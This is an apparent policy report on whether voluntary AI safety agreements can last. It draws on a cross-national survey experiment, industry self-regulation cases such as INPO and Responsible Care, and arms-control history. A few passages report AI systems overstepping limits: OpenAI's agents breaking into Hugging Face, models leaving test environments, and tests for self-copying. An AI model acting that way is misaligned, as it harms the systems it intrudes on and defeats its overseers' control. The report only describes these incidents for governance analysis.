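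Each person saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, for a total of 256,302 proposals across all respondents. A short text before each set of three pairs described benefits and risks. Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. Lundgren and Tallberg had registered their main hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

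People chose proposals aimed at safety roughly 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. This somewhat understates the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so it couldn't affect the choice. When one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation, people must have chosen safety about 60% of the time. Averaged over the seven countries, people preferred government to technology firms by only about 3 points, and international rules to national ones by about as much.

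The small preference for government is also less stable. Compared with the first set of proposals people saw, it was about 4 points stronger in the second and 3 points stronger in the third. Since it averaged only about 3 points, it must have been close to zero at the start. People may have come to favour government as they thought more about the subject, or they may have answered differently as they got tired.

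### What the seven publics preferred

The table gives average agreement that AI requires regulation, from 1 to 7, and the choices people made in the experiment.

| Country | AI requires regulation | Safety or innovation | Government or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | 5.59 | No significant preference | Government | National |
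| Germany | 5.30 | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, modestly | No significant preference | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No significant preference | International |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |

Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time even if they had no preference (p = 0.072), which is above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. India's preference was also just short of significance, according to Lundgren and Tallberg's supplement.

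Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about growth from technology, and that people in countries whose governments are less equipped to handle complex technologies are more open to letting companies write the rules. These are reasonable guesses, but the comparison covers only seven countries, and many other differences between them could explain the pattern.

Safety mattered about four times as much to people as who writes the rules, so on average they preferred safety rules from companies to innovation rules from governments. Even the less popular features got average ratings above the midpoint of the scale. The public therefore doesn't seem to reject rules just because companies wrote them.

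The Accord resembles a national safety rule written by companies. In the pooled results, all four combinations that aim at safety beat all four that aim at innovation, and the Accord's combination should rank last among the four safety combinations. This ranking is an inference, because Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask respondents about the Accord or any other real agreement. They also called every proposal "regulation", including those from technology firms, so respondents may have imagined rules that companies had to obey, and an unenforceable promise might have done worse.

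The experiment also compared 1,632 people who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 who had none of these. The better-off group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government was 8.6 points stronger. Executives and officials who negotiate an agreement mostly belong to that group, so they may underestimate how much the wider public cares about safety if they judge by their acquaintances.

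### Why the answers are hard to compare

Dynata, the survey company, recruited at least 2,000 people in each country through online panels, which miss people who don't use the internet much. Few people with little education took part in India, South Africa and the UK. Dynata corrected for this by giving their answers more weight. In India, one person could count for as much as 17 average respondents, so a handful of unusual answers can shift the national result. The safety preference in China and India is statistically significant only without the weights.

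Some respondents also weren't reading closely. 39% failed an attention check that required them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok", whatever news sources they used. The failure rate ranged from 29% in South Africa to 53% in India. The results were slightly stronger among those who passed, so inattention probably weakened the measured preference rather than creating it.

Professional translators put the questionnaire into each country's languages, but a word and its translation don't always mean exactly the same thing. The German *Sicherheit* and the Chinese *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so a German or Chinese respondent might think of national defence where an American thinks of accidents.

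"Safety" can also mean different things within one language. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a survey of 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States about how developers should adjust AI output. In this survey, safety meant measures such as blocking instructions for weapons. Both publics supported accuracy and safety most, ahead of reducing bias and promoting a better picture of society. But Americans supported all four aims more than Germans did, whereas in the seven-country experiment both had a strong preference for safety. Americans may want more moderation of AI output, or they may just be more likely to agree with whatever a survey proposes.

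Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute mainly to differences in how people in different countries use rating scales. They therefore rely on respondents' choices between proposals, since someone who likes everything still has to pick one. Chinese answers on whether AI requires regulation also varied the least among the seven countries, with a standard deviation of 1.00, compared with 1.44 to 1.97 elsewhere.

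Political caution could also produce this pattern, though the experiment doesn't test for it. The Chinese government is openly proud of regulating AI, so in China it is safe to agree that AI requires regulation, and to choose government over firms and national over international rules. The experiment offers some protection because respondents choose between bundles of features, and a single choice doesn't reveal their opinion of any one feature. But a cautious respondent could still choose the bundle containing the words "government authorities" each time. Chinese respondents' preference for government may therefore be weaker than it looks, and there is no good way to tell by how much.

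All of these comparisons are limited because the surveys were done at different times. Lundgren and Tallberg did theirs before the hacking incidents of 2026, and the American polls of September came after. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who thought AI was riskier preferred safety more strongly. If people elsewhere grew equally worried after the incidents, the December 2025 figures understate the demand for safety today.

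### Signatories that answer to different publics

No study has tested how these national differences affect a shared agreement, so what follows is inference.

An agreement is easiest to sustain when all its signatories come from one country. All six companies that signed the Accord are American, and the American public strongly prefers safety and leans towards government control. The companies face roughly the same voters and the same Congress, so none can expect a much milder reaction than the others if it breaks its word. That should make the Accord somewhat easier to sustain than the Seoul commitments, whose signatories come from several continents.

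In the game, an agreement can fail when only some companies face public backlash. Suppose two companies both give the next period's payoff a weight of 0.4. The first company's public would punish a broken promise with a one-time loss of 2, which lowers the minimum weight at which the company keeps its promise to 0.25, so it keeps the promise. The second company faces no such punishment, so its minimum is 0.5 and it breaks the promise. If the first company then gives up as well, the agreement fails despite strong public support in that company's country.

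Public opinion abroad can also affect the large developers, since they sell their models in many countries. British parliamentarians, for example, put pressure on Google, an American company, over its missing safety report. A foreign public can have some influence on a company that has offices, customers or regulators to satisfy in that country, but much less on one that sells mostly at home.

Many Chinese developers probably come closer to that second case, because their most important audience is the state. Zhang and colleagues explain that, under rules from 2023, a company must register a generative AI service and pass a security assessment before releasing it if the service could influence public opinion. Public anger can still matter in China, but mainly by worrying officials, who can act against a company without waiting for an election.

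A Chinese company would therefore gain more at home by satisfying its regulator than by keeping a promise made at a foreign summit. That might help explain why the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments have published no safety frameworks, though some signatories from other countries haven't either.

Chinese companies may also do safety work that outsiders never see. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results. If officials have seen them, the tests may have served their purpose inside China. But unpublished results can't reassure foreign rivals that DeepSeek is being careful, and an agreement to slow down together depends on that reassurance.

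Public demand for international rules is weakest in China and the United States, where such an agreement would need it most. Respondents in China preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, while those in the other five countries preferred international rules. An American president would still be free to negotiate with China, since few voters seem to object to international rules as such. Chinese respondents did seem to object, particularly on military AI, if their answers were sincere.

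Separate national agreements with the same content might fit these preferences better than one international text. Chinese companies could promise their own government to run tests, and American companies could promise to run the same tests under the Accord, so neither public would have to accept rules from abroad. Each side would still want evidence that the other was running the tests, and public opinion in either country is unlikely to provide it.

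## Industry agreements in other fields that broke or held

The oldest AI agreement dates from 2023, so nobody knows how well these agreements will last. Voluntary agreements in other industries have come under heavier attack or have had decades to succeed or fail. The six cases here are well documented and ended differently. They are not a representative sample, so they can show how an agreement breaks or holds, but not how often.

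### The climate alliances of insurers and banks

The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance began in 2021 with backing from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Its members promised to cut the net greenhouse gas emissions of the business they insured to zero by 2050 by changing their underwriting criteria and working with clients, according to ESG Today's *Insurers Exit Net Zero Insurance Alliance as U.S. Political Pressure Builds*.

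On 15 May 2023, 23 state attorneys general wrote to the 30 insurers that then belonged to the alliance, the law firm Debevoise (2023) reports. All 23 came from Republican-led states, and they argued that the shared targets "appear to violate" state and federal antitrust laws, according to S&P Global. In the letter, which the Kentucky Attorney General (2023) published, they also blamed the push to cut emissions for high fuel prices and "record-breaking inflation". The alliance probably caused little of this, since it was only two years old and its target was for 2050. But the attorneys general didn't have to prove their claim, because the insurers that received the letter already faced the prospect of an investigation.

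Swiss Re, a founding member, left within about a week. Axa, Allianz, Scor and Sompo confirmed their departures the same week, and Lloyd's of London and an Australian insurer announced theirs on 26 May. The Utah Attorney General (2023), who had led the effort, publicised Swiss Re's exit and listed Munich Re, Hannover Re and Zurich as earlier departures. Those three had left before the letter arrived, so the letter sped up departures that had already begun. UNEP closed the alliance in 2024 and replaced it with a discussion forum.

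UNEP said that the companies that left were "particularly those with significant US business and exposure". Most of the insurers named here have their headquarters in Europe, so where a company sold insurance mattered, not where it was based. In a Reuters analysis carried by Insurance Journal (2023), Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, said he saw no merit in the antitrust accusations. Curtis Ravenel, an adviser to the umbrella group for climate alliances in finance, told Reuters that the attorneys general were exploiting fear of their authority, and that insurers were less used to political pressure than banks. He did not expect many departures from the other alliances.

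He turned out to be wrong about the banks. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, also founded in 2021, had nearly 150 members at its peak. After Donald Trump won the November 2024 presidential election, six major US banks left, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America, and Canadian and Japanese lenders followed, according to an AFP report in Terra Daily. Profit's *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) adds that some US lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust rules. On 27 August 2025 the alliance's steering group asked the remaining members to vote on ending membership, according to UNEP's finance arm (UNEP FI, 2025). Bloomberg's *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus* (2025) reports that the alliance ceased operations on 3 October, though its guidance on setting targets stays public.

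The Nordic bank Nordea was among those that stayed until the vote. It said it remained committed to net-zero emissions by 2050 and had followed the alliance's guidance in setting its interim targets. A bank that does most of its business in the Nordic countries has less to fear from American politicians than a Wall Street bank does, but one bank is weak evidence for a general rule.

Members could leave the alliances without giving up the underlying goal, which probably made the alliances easier to break. Lloyd's gave no reason for its exit and said it was still committed to its own sustainability strategy. In the repeated game, a company can avoid a political attack on loyal members only by breaking its promise, and it then loses the benefits of cooperation. But an insurer could escape the attack by resigning and still tell its customers that it had a climate target.

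It is less clear how much changed in practice when the alliances closed. If every former member kept its targets, only a discussion group was lost. But if members had been setting stricter targets because their rivals were too, the closures also removed that incentive. AI companies could likewise keep some of their joint promises alone, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, but a promise to slow down together would be worth much less to a company acting alone.

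### The advertising alliance

The Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) closed within days of being sued. The World Federation of Advertisers ran it to help companies avoid placing advertisements beside harmful content. The Current's *‘A dangerous precedent’* quotes the federation as saying that GARM provided "voluntary and pro-competitive tools", so each advertiser could decide where to spend its money.

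GARM's critics thought the advertisers were making decisions together. In July 2024 the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee said in a report that GARM had probably violated federal antitrust law, according to Silicon Republic's *Not-for-profit ad group GARM shuts down after X lawsuit*. On 6 August, Elon Musk's social network X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and four member companies (Unilever, Mars, CVS Health and Orsted), accusing them of coordinating a pause in advertising after Musk bought the network in 2022, Fortune (2024) reported. X claimed that 18 GARM members had stopped advertising there and that dozens of others had cut their spending.

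By 8 August the federation had decided to discontinue GARM, and Fortune (2024) reported that the committee's Republicans and X's chief executive were claiming victory. The federation publicly confirmed the decision the next day. According to Marketing Week's *WFA makes ‘difficult decision’ to discontinue GARM following X lawsuit*, the federation said that the allegations misconstrued GARM's purpose and had "drained" its resources, and that GARM, a small non-profit initiative, couldn't afford to fight the case.

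Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee later published a rebuttal arguing that the majority had quoted documents selectively and that advertisers had a legitimate shared interest in keeping their brands away from harmful posts. The closure doesn't show who was right, because no court had ruled on the dispute when it happened. The same is true of the climate alliances, which were also damaged by accusations that no court had ruled on.

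GARM's members included some of the world's largest advertisers, which could easily have paid for a defence. But their agreement depended on a small organisation, and they had little reason to rescue it because each could still choose where to advertise. The Accord has no such central organisation, but its signatories rely on evaluators, including nonprofits such as METR. An opponent who wanted to disrupt checks on frontier developers might find it cheaper to sue an evaluator than the companies. Musk, who cheered the suit against GARM as a "war", has since signed the Accord, and his company SpaceXAI is a defendant in the subscribers' suit over an alleged agreement to slow down.

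### The carmakers who stayed with California

In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed in principle with California on stricter limits on greenhouse gas emissions from new cars than the Trump administration wanted. The White House dismissed the deal as a "P.R. stunt", according to a press report carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists, and the Justice Department began investigating whether the four had broken antitrust law by limiting consumers' choice. Competition Policy International reports that the department sent all four formal demands for information about how they reached the agreement. That September the administration also determined that California could not set its own emission standards.

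None of the four withdrew. The Justice Department dropped its inquiry in February 2020 without bringing a case. In August 2020 the carmakers signed final agreements, and Volvo joined them, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Major Automakers Finalize “Framework Agreements on Clean Cars” with California*. The companies promised to reduce emissions every year through model year 2026.

The carmakers faced the same legal accusation as the insurers, from a more powerful accuser, but they stayed in their agreement. One difference is that they had made their promise to a regulator, California, which was suing to recover its authority over emissions. If it won, the carmakers would face the state's rules whether or not they had signed. No regulator was ready to impose the same target on insurers that left their alliance.

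The form of the final deal also helped. The California Air Resources Board's *Framework Agreements on Clean Cars* describes "individual bilateral agreements". Each company signed with the state rather than with its rivals, which makes an agreement between competitors harder to prove.

Carmakers also plan models years in advance, and they had to design cars for 2026 without knowing who would be president by then. The state board said the agreements would give the industry certainty, which was useful to these companies. A company can more easily keep a promise under political pressure when the promise helps it plan than when it only costs money.

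The bet on California worked for a while, since the Biden administration restored the state's authority in 2022. But in June 2025 Trump signed resolutions that blocked California's next set of car rules. That weakens the state's bargaining position in any successor agreement, which carmakers may soon need because the 2020 agreements end with the model year that is now finishing. The 2020 agreements therefore seem to have survived pressure from the first Trump administration, but that doesn't show whether they made cars cleaner than the companies would have built anyway.

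### How the nuclear operators inspect each other

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has lasted 47 years. American electricity companies set it up after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in March 1979. In a transcript published by the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the institute's leaders recalls that by April and May of that year many in the industry had seen that they needed "a mechanism to help each other focus on safety".

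They had a selfish reason to do so. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission studied INPO as a model for the oil industry. It concluded, as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, that an industry's reputation and perhaps its viability "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members". A well-run nuclear company could lose its business because of an accident at another company's plant. Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, is named after this predicament and describes the change in nuclear safety after Three Mile Island as a surprising success for self-regulation.

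INPO's main tool is a long inspection. NEI Nuclear Notes' *BP Spill Commission Recommends Self-Regulator for Oil Industry Based on Nuclear Model* (2011), from the industry's own lobby, quotes the commission's description of the stages:

1. Inspectors spend two weeks preparing and analysing data that the plant has sent in advance.
2. They spend two weeks at the plant.
3. They spend a week reviewing their findings and writing the report.
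4. They may spend another week going over it with INPO's president.

In 2011 an INPO inspection team usually had about 20 members, some from INPO and others on loan from other operators. The teams visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every 24 months, according to the Oil & Gas Journal. INPO still uses loaned employees, with 300 staff and about 60 people on loan (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*). Engineers on loan also take good ideas from rivals' plants back to their own.

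INPO then grades every plant and presents the grades at a conference of the companies' chief executives. The public doesn't see the grades, but the chief executive of a badly graded plant has to face other executives whose companies depend on that plant avoiding an accident.

Besides avoiding embarrassment, nuclear operators have a financial reason to care about safety at one another's plants. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, they share the cost of a large accident at any one plant. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC, argues that this made the operators one another's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get cover. If a hypothetical accident caused $5 billion of damage beyond the plant's own insurance, and 100 reactors shared it equally, the owner of a single, perfectly run reactor would owe $50 million. Such an owner has a good reason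 to want inspectors in everyone else's plants, and to put up with them in its own. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that commercial insurers also use INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

INPO is backed by the threat of action from the regulator, the NRC. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO has twice chosen to show the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one of those cases the NRC inspected the plant and ordered a shutdown. Although there have been only two such cases, the threat works on every other operator as well. In King and Lenox's summary, Rees attributes INPO's success to its small membership, regulation that limited competition between members, and the NRC's presence as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

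### How good is the evidence for INPO?

American nuclear plants became safer and more reliable. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. The report credits the substantial improvement since then to the industry's commitment, with INPO's support. Camacho cites 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. INPO's Jeff Place says recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so safer operation also saved the members money.

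It is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the NRC also changed its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, describes a more basic problem with evaluating programmes in concentrated industries. When almost every company joins at the same time, no similar non-members are left to compare them with.

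INPO has also lasted partly because it has faced little political opposition. No president has called it a cartel, and no group of attorneys general has told its members to leave. Its record shows that a voluntary body can keep its members for decades in normal conditions, but not that it can keep them under the kind of political pressure the insurers gave in to.

In March 2026 the NRC approved a leaner inspection programme, which may be a harder test for INPO. The changes would cut the annual hours of direct inspection at power plants by 38%, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). NRC (2026) presents the programme as more focused on risk. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified such plans by pointing to the industry's own safety culture, and he told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The argument is partly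 circular, because one reason companies submit to INPO is that the NRC might act if they didn't.

New companies are entering the industry. Camacho found that only one of the nine in the Department of Energy's pilot programme for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo, which is backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, hopes to join. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors, which suggests that the regulator's plans affect whether companies volunteer. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said that start-ups question anything that doesn't contribute directly to profit, and that they haven't seen the gains in reliability that older members have.

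The repeated game doesn't account for new entrants like these. An accident at a start-up's reactor would hurt every member of INPO, but the members can't expel a company that never joined. Many of these start-ups are still years from producing electricity, and Place says INPO has signed confidentiality agreements with another seven companies, so the start-ups could still join before then.

### Responsible Care: a promise without penalties

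The American chemical industry also acted after a disaster, the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and people who didn't live near a plant made little distinction between chemical companies. In October 1989 the industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

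King and Lenox describe a programme with ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes listed what a company had to do but set no targets for results. A member had to work on the "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", for example, but it set its own target, and King and Lenox observe that it could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's own board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never had.

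The association's former president had invited the public to "track us". In 1998, staff and volunteers from the campaign group PIRG telephoned 187 plants owned by members in 25 states with seven basic questions. At 72 of the plants (39%), they couldn't reach anyone who would answer them (PIRG 1998). PIRG was a critic of the industry, but anyone could have repeated the calls.

### What King and Lenox measured

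King and Lenox had much better data than is usual for a voluntary programme, because a federal law made factories report their toxic emissions. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were in the programme in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

They first weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, using the amount a company may spill before it has to report an emergency. That amount is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. To avoid rating a plant as dirty just because it is large, they then worked out how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level. Finally, they compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

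Members started out dirtier than comparable companies. Some may have joined to deflect criticism, or companies with a problem may have wanted help with it. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members in the simpler of two statistical models. In the other, which removes fixed differences between companies or plants, membership had no significant effect. King and Lenox therefore warn against concluding that the programme did harm, but are more confident that it did not help reduce emissions.

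The chemical industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and the industry improved faster after Responsible Care began. But the programme's members improved no faster than they had before, so the acceleration came from companies outside it. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have turned critics' attention towards companies that hadn't joined. If they are right, Responsible Care protected its members from pressure while pushing other companies to improve.

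### Later studies

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought the evidence was weaker than it looked. Companies choose whether to join, and those that join may differ in ways that also affect their pollution. Few plants changed their membership during the period, so the second model had few changes to draw on. King and Lenox had also relied on a reported ratio of each year's production to the previous year's, and a plant whose output fell by 20% might report that ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80.

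They looked for something that affects whether a company joins but doesn't directly affect the plant they were studying. Suppose Dow Chemical faces strong local pressure at a plant in New Jersey. That makes joining more attractive to Dow, and if Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey doesn't by itself clean up Louisiana, so a change there is more likely to come from the programme. The method would fail if Dow copied its New Jersey improvements in Louisiana for reasons unrelated to Responsible Care.

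A working paper covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 found no reduction in pollution per employee. In some versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution was 7% to 9% higher than it would otherwise have been. The final estimate, from a larger set of plants, was about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution. The exact size depends on the method, but the better data also showed no reduction in pollution from the programme.

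Estimates for the same years suggest that membership did reduce accidents, by between 0.66 and 2.99 per 100 plants each year, again depending on the method. The difference makes sense because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and attracts press coverage, whereas most people never notice when a plant fails to reduce its emissions gradually. Responsible Care may have worked best where its members already had strong reasons to improve and could learn how from one another.

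The association responded to criticism. In October 2002 it told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders verified. From 2005 it required members to have outside certification.

Third-party certification had no statistically significant effect on the number or severity of accidents, according to Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*. The study covered 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in accidents at members' facilities after 2005 with the change at non-members' facilities over the same years, to cancel out industry-wide trends. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible average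 effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same period.

A small effect may not show up in the statistics, especially for accidents, which are rare. But most likely, certifiers were checking the wrong thing. A company can pass an audit that only confirms it has a system for setting its own targets without setting a demanding one. The same could happen under the Accord, which lets its signatories set the standards.

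### The cases side by side

| Agreement | Pressure | What members did | Main reason to stay or leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers' climate alliance | Letter from 23 attorneys general, 2023 | Many left within two weeks | US business at risk, and leavers could keep their own targets |
| Banks' climate alliance | Antitrust allegations, Trump's election | Large North American and Japanese banks left, the rest voted to end it | As for insurers |
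| Advertising alliance (GARM) | Congressional report, lawsuit by X, 2024 | The federation closed it within days | The organisation couldn't afford a defence |
| Carmakers and California | White House criticism, antitrust inquiry, 2019 | All four stayed, Volvo joined | A state regulator on the other side, and certainty for planning |
| Nuclear operators (INPO) | Fear of another accident, little political attack | Every nuclear utility belongs | Shared liability, peer grades, and the NRC |
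| Responsible Care | Public distrust after Bhopal | Stayed, with little effect on emissions | Membership was cheap and gave some protection |

The agreements that broke had little in common except that members could leave with little penalty and gained immediate relief by doing so. INPO and the California deal held best, and in both cases an outside body could make business harder for a company that left. Responsible Care also kept its members, but it required so little of them that they had no reason to leave.

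Two successes are too few to establish that a regulator is necessary. The carmakers also had long planning cycles, and the nuclear operators shared their liability, so these factors, rather than the regulators, may explain why the agreements held. A different set of six agreements might well show a different pattern.

### What carries over to AI

There are few frontier developers, which should help an agreement between them hold. INPO had 26 member companies with reactors in 2011, and the Accord has six signatories. Six companies can watch each other more easily than 160 chemical producers can, and each knows the others would notice if it left. But electricity companies in 1979 weren't competing for customers, so a nuclear operator lost nothing by helping a neighbour run its reactor safely. A frontier developer that shares what it has learned may help a rival release its next model sooner.

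AI also changes much faster than what these industries inspected. INPO could visit a plant every two years because the same reactor would still be there. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 5.5 in 16 months, so an inspector on INPO's schedule could have missed several generations of models. The embedded evaluators suit this pace better, provided they stay, but Apollo's current term at OpenAI is four months.

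AI companies' conduct is also harder to observe than that of nuclear or chemical companies. A reactor shutdown is noticeable because the reactor stops delivering electricity, and King and Lenox could grade thousands of chemical plants because the law required those plants to report what they released. They concluded that self-regulation may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders", and warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. That is currently true of AI, because no public register records how often a company's models leave their test environments.

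The public tends to judge AI companies together, as it does nuclear operators. But unlike nuclear operators, AI companies don't have to share the cost when one of them causes damage. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no law made Anthropic or Google pay part of the damage, so neither had a nuclear operator's financial reason to insist on inspecting OpenAI beforehand.

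## Agreements between states undone by domestic politics

Governments also make promises that no court can force them to keep. A government may want to keep such a promise and still break it, because its legislature, armed forces or voters won't go along. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, calls this involuntary defection. In voluntary defection, the ordinary kind, a government cheats because it benefits from cheating. The repeated game covers only voluntary defection, since it treats each player as a single decision-maker weighing its payoffs.

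### Bargaining at two tables

Putnam describes a national leader as playing at two tables. Leaders bargain with one another at the international table, and legislators, officials and interest groups at the domestic table decide whether to accept the result. Putnam calls this acceptance "ratification" even when nobody votes. For example, ratification fails if a country's unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has negotiated.

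A country's win-set is the set of agreements its domestic players would accept, and two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. Suppose countries A and B are dividing 100 units of some benefit. A's legislature will accept any deal that gives A at least 40, and B's will accept any deal that gives B at least 30, so any deal that gives A between 40 and 70 can pass. If B starts requiring a two-thirds majority, and the extra legislators it needs want at least 50 for B, the range shrinks to between 40 and 50 for A. This helps B's negotiator, who can truthfully say that her legislature would reject anything less than 50. If B requires unanimity and the last holdout wants at least 65 for B, no deal is possible, because A would get at most 35 and its legislature requires 40.

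Opponents at home can strengthen a negotiator's bargaining position, but they can also block the deal. Putnam thinks the American requirement that two-thirds of the Senate approve a treaty has both effects and makes other countries warier of dealing with the United States.

Domestic politics can also help an agreement survive. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and President Jimmy Carter promised to let American oil prices rise to world levels. Germany and Japan irreversibly enacted their stimulus measures more than six months before Carter acted, so he could have broken his promise after getting what he wanted. He kept it, partly because some of his economic officials wanted the policy and could use the promise to argue for it.

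Putnam mainly explains how a deal gets accepted. Aoki (2018), in *The Domestic Politics of Implementation*, finds that the domestic contest over a deal continues after it is accepted, whenever a legislature votes on funding or an official decides how generously to read a clause.

### Japan and the naval limits

In the Washington treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American or British one. The London treaty of April 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan's naval staff wanted 70% of American strength, which it considered the minimum for defeating a fleet that had crossed the Pacific. Japan's negotiators got 69.75% overall but only about 60% in heavy cruisers, which the staff cared about most. The United States agreed to delay its last three heavy cruisers so that Japan would stay near 70% in that class until the next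 conference.

Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi had just won an absolute majority in parliament, so the treaty had enough support by ordinary democratic standards. But Putnam notes that the prevailing reading of the constitution gave the military a special role in ratification. Admiral Katō Kanji, the chief of the naval staff, claimed that the cabinet had usurped the emperor's command of the armed forces by overruling his officers, and the opposition party took up the charge.

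Hamaguchi got the treaty ratified anyway. It took effect on 27 October 1930, and on 14 November an ultranationalist shot him at Tokyo Station. Hamaguchi died in August 1931. In May 1932 young naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, even though he had helped lead the opposition's attack on the treaty.

The limits stayed in force after both men died. In December 1934 Japan gave formal notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, as the treaty's rules required, and both sets of limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Some of Japan's cruisers exceeded the limit of 10,000 tons per ship, as did some of Italy's, but cheating played little part in the quarrel.

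Japan's interests had also changed after its army seized Manchuria in September 1931. The seizure made war with the United States more likely and a smaller navy harder to accept. The United States, which had built less than the treaties allowed, then began to catch up.

Historians disagree about which of these causes mattered more. Some see 1930 as the turning point, because the dispute united the treaty's enemies in the navy, who later forced many of its defenders into retirement. Others think expansion in China would have led Japan to leave the treaties no matter who ran the navy. The order of events doesn't settle the question. The backlash began more than a year before the conquest of Manchuria, so the conquest can't have caused it. But Japan stayed in the treaties for four years after it began, so the backlash probably wasn't enough by itself to make Japan leave.

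### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994, after a crisis in which Washington had considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear site. North Korea promised to freeze, and eventually dismantle, the reactors and related plants that could supply plutonium for bombs. About a month after the signing, international inspectors were monitoring the freeze at five facilities, according to GAO (1998), the auditing arm of Congress.

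President Bill Clinton's administration expected Congress to resist, so it did not submit the agreement as a treaty and paid for the first steps out of emergency funds. Less than three weeks after the signing, the Republicans, who were mostly sceptical of the deal, won both houses of Congress. The table, which mostly follows Aoki, shows what became of the main American promises.

| American promise | Due | What happened |
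|---|---|---|
| 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year | Every year until the first reactor was ready | Delivered until late 2002, often late |
| Two nuclear power reactors less suited to making bombs | Target date of 2003 | Never finished |
| Lower barriers to trade and investment | January 1995 | A few restrictions eased on time, most not until 1999 or later |
| A liaison office in each capital | After technical talks | Never opened |

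Congress could slow the oil deliveries without voting against the agreement, because it controlled the money. At the end of 1994 the administration capped its yearly contribution at $30 million, although it expected the oil to cost $50 million. It hoped other countries would pay the rest, but they didn't pay enough. Jones (1999) told a House committee in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* that 1.9 million tons had cost about $222 million by July 1999. At that average price, a year's supply cost about $58 million, nearly twice the cap. A U.S. Senate subcommittee later met to ask why the consortium that bought the oil was $47 million in debt. By 2002 the yearly cost had passed $100 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002).

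The oil delays caused by the shortage of American money also made the agreement harder to verify. Meters measured the oil burned at seven North Korean plants, but nobody monitored oil in storage. North Korea said it stockpiled oil because deliveries were irregular, and by June 1999 it held about 110,000 tons in tanks and open pits. American officials thought it had used perhaps 5% of the oil for unauthorised purposes.

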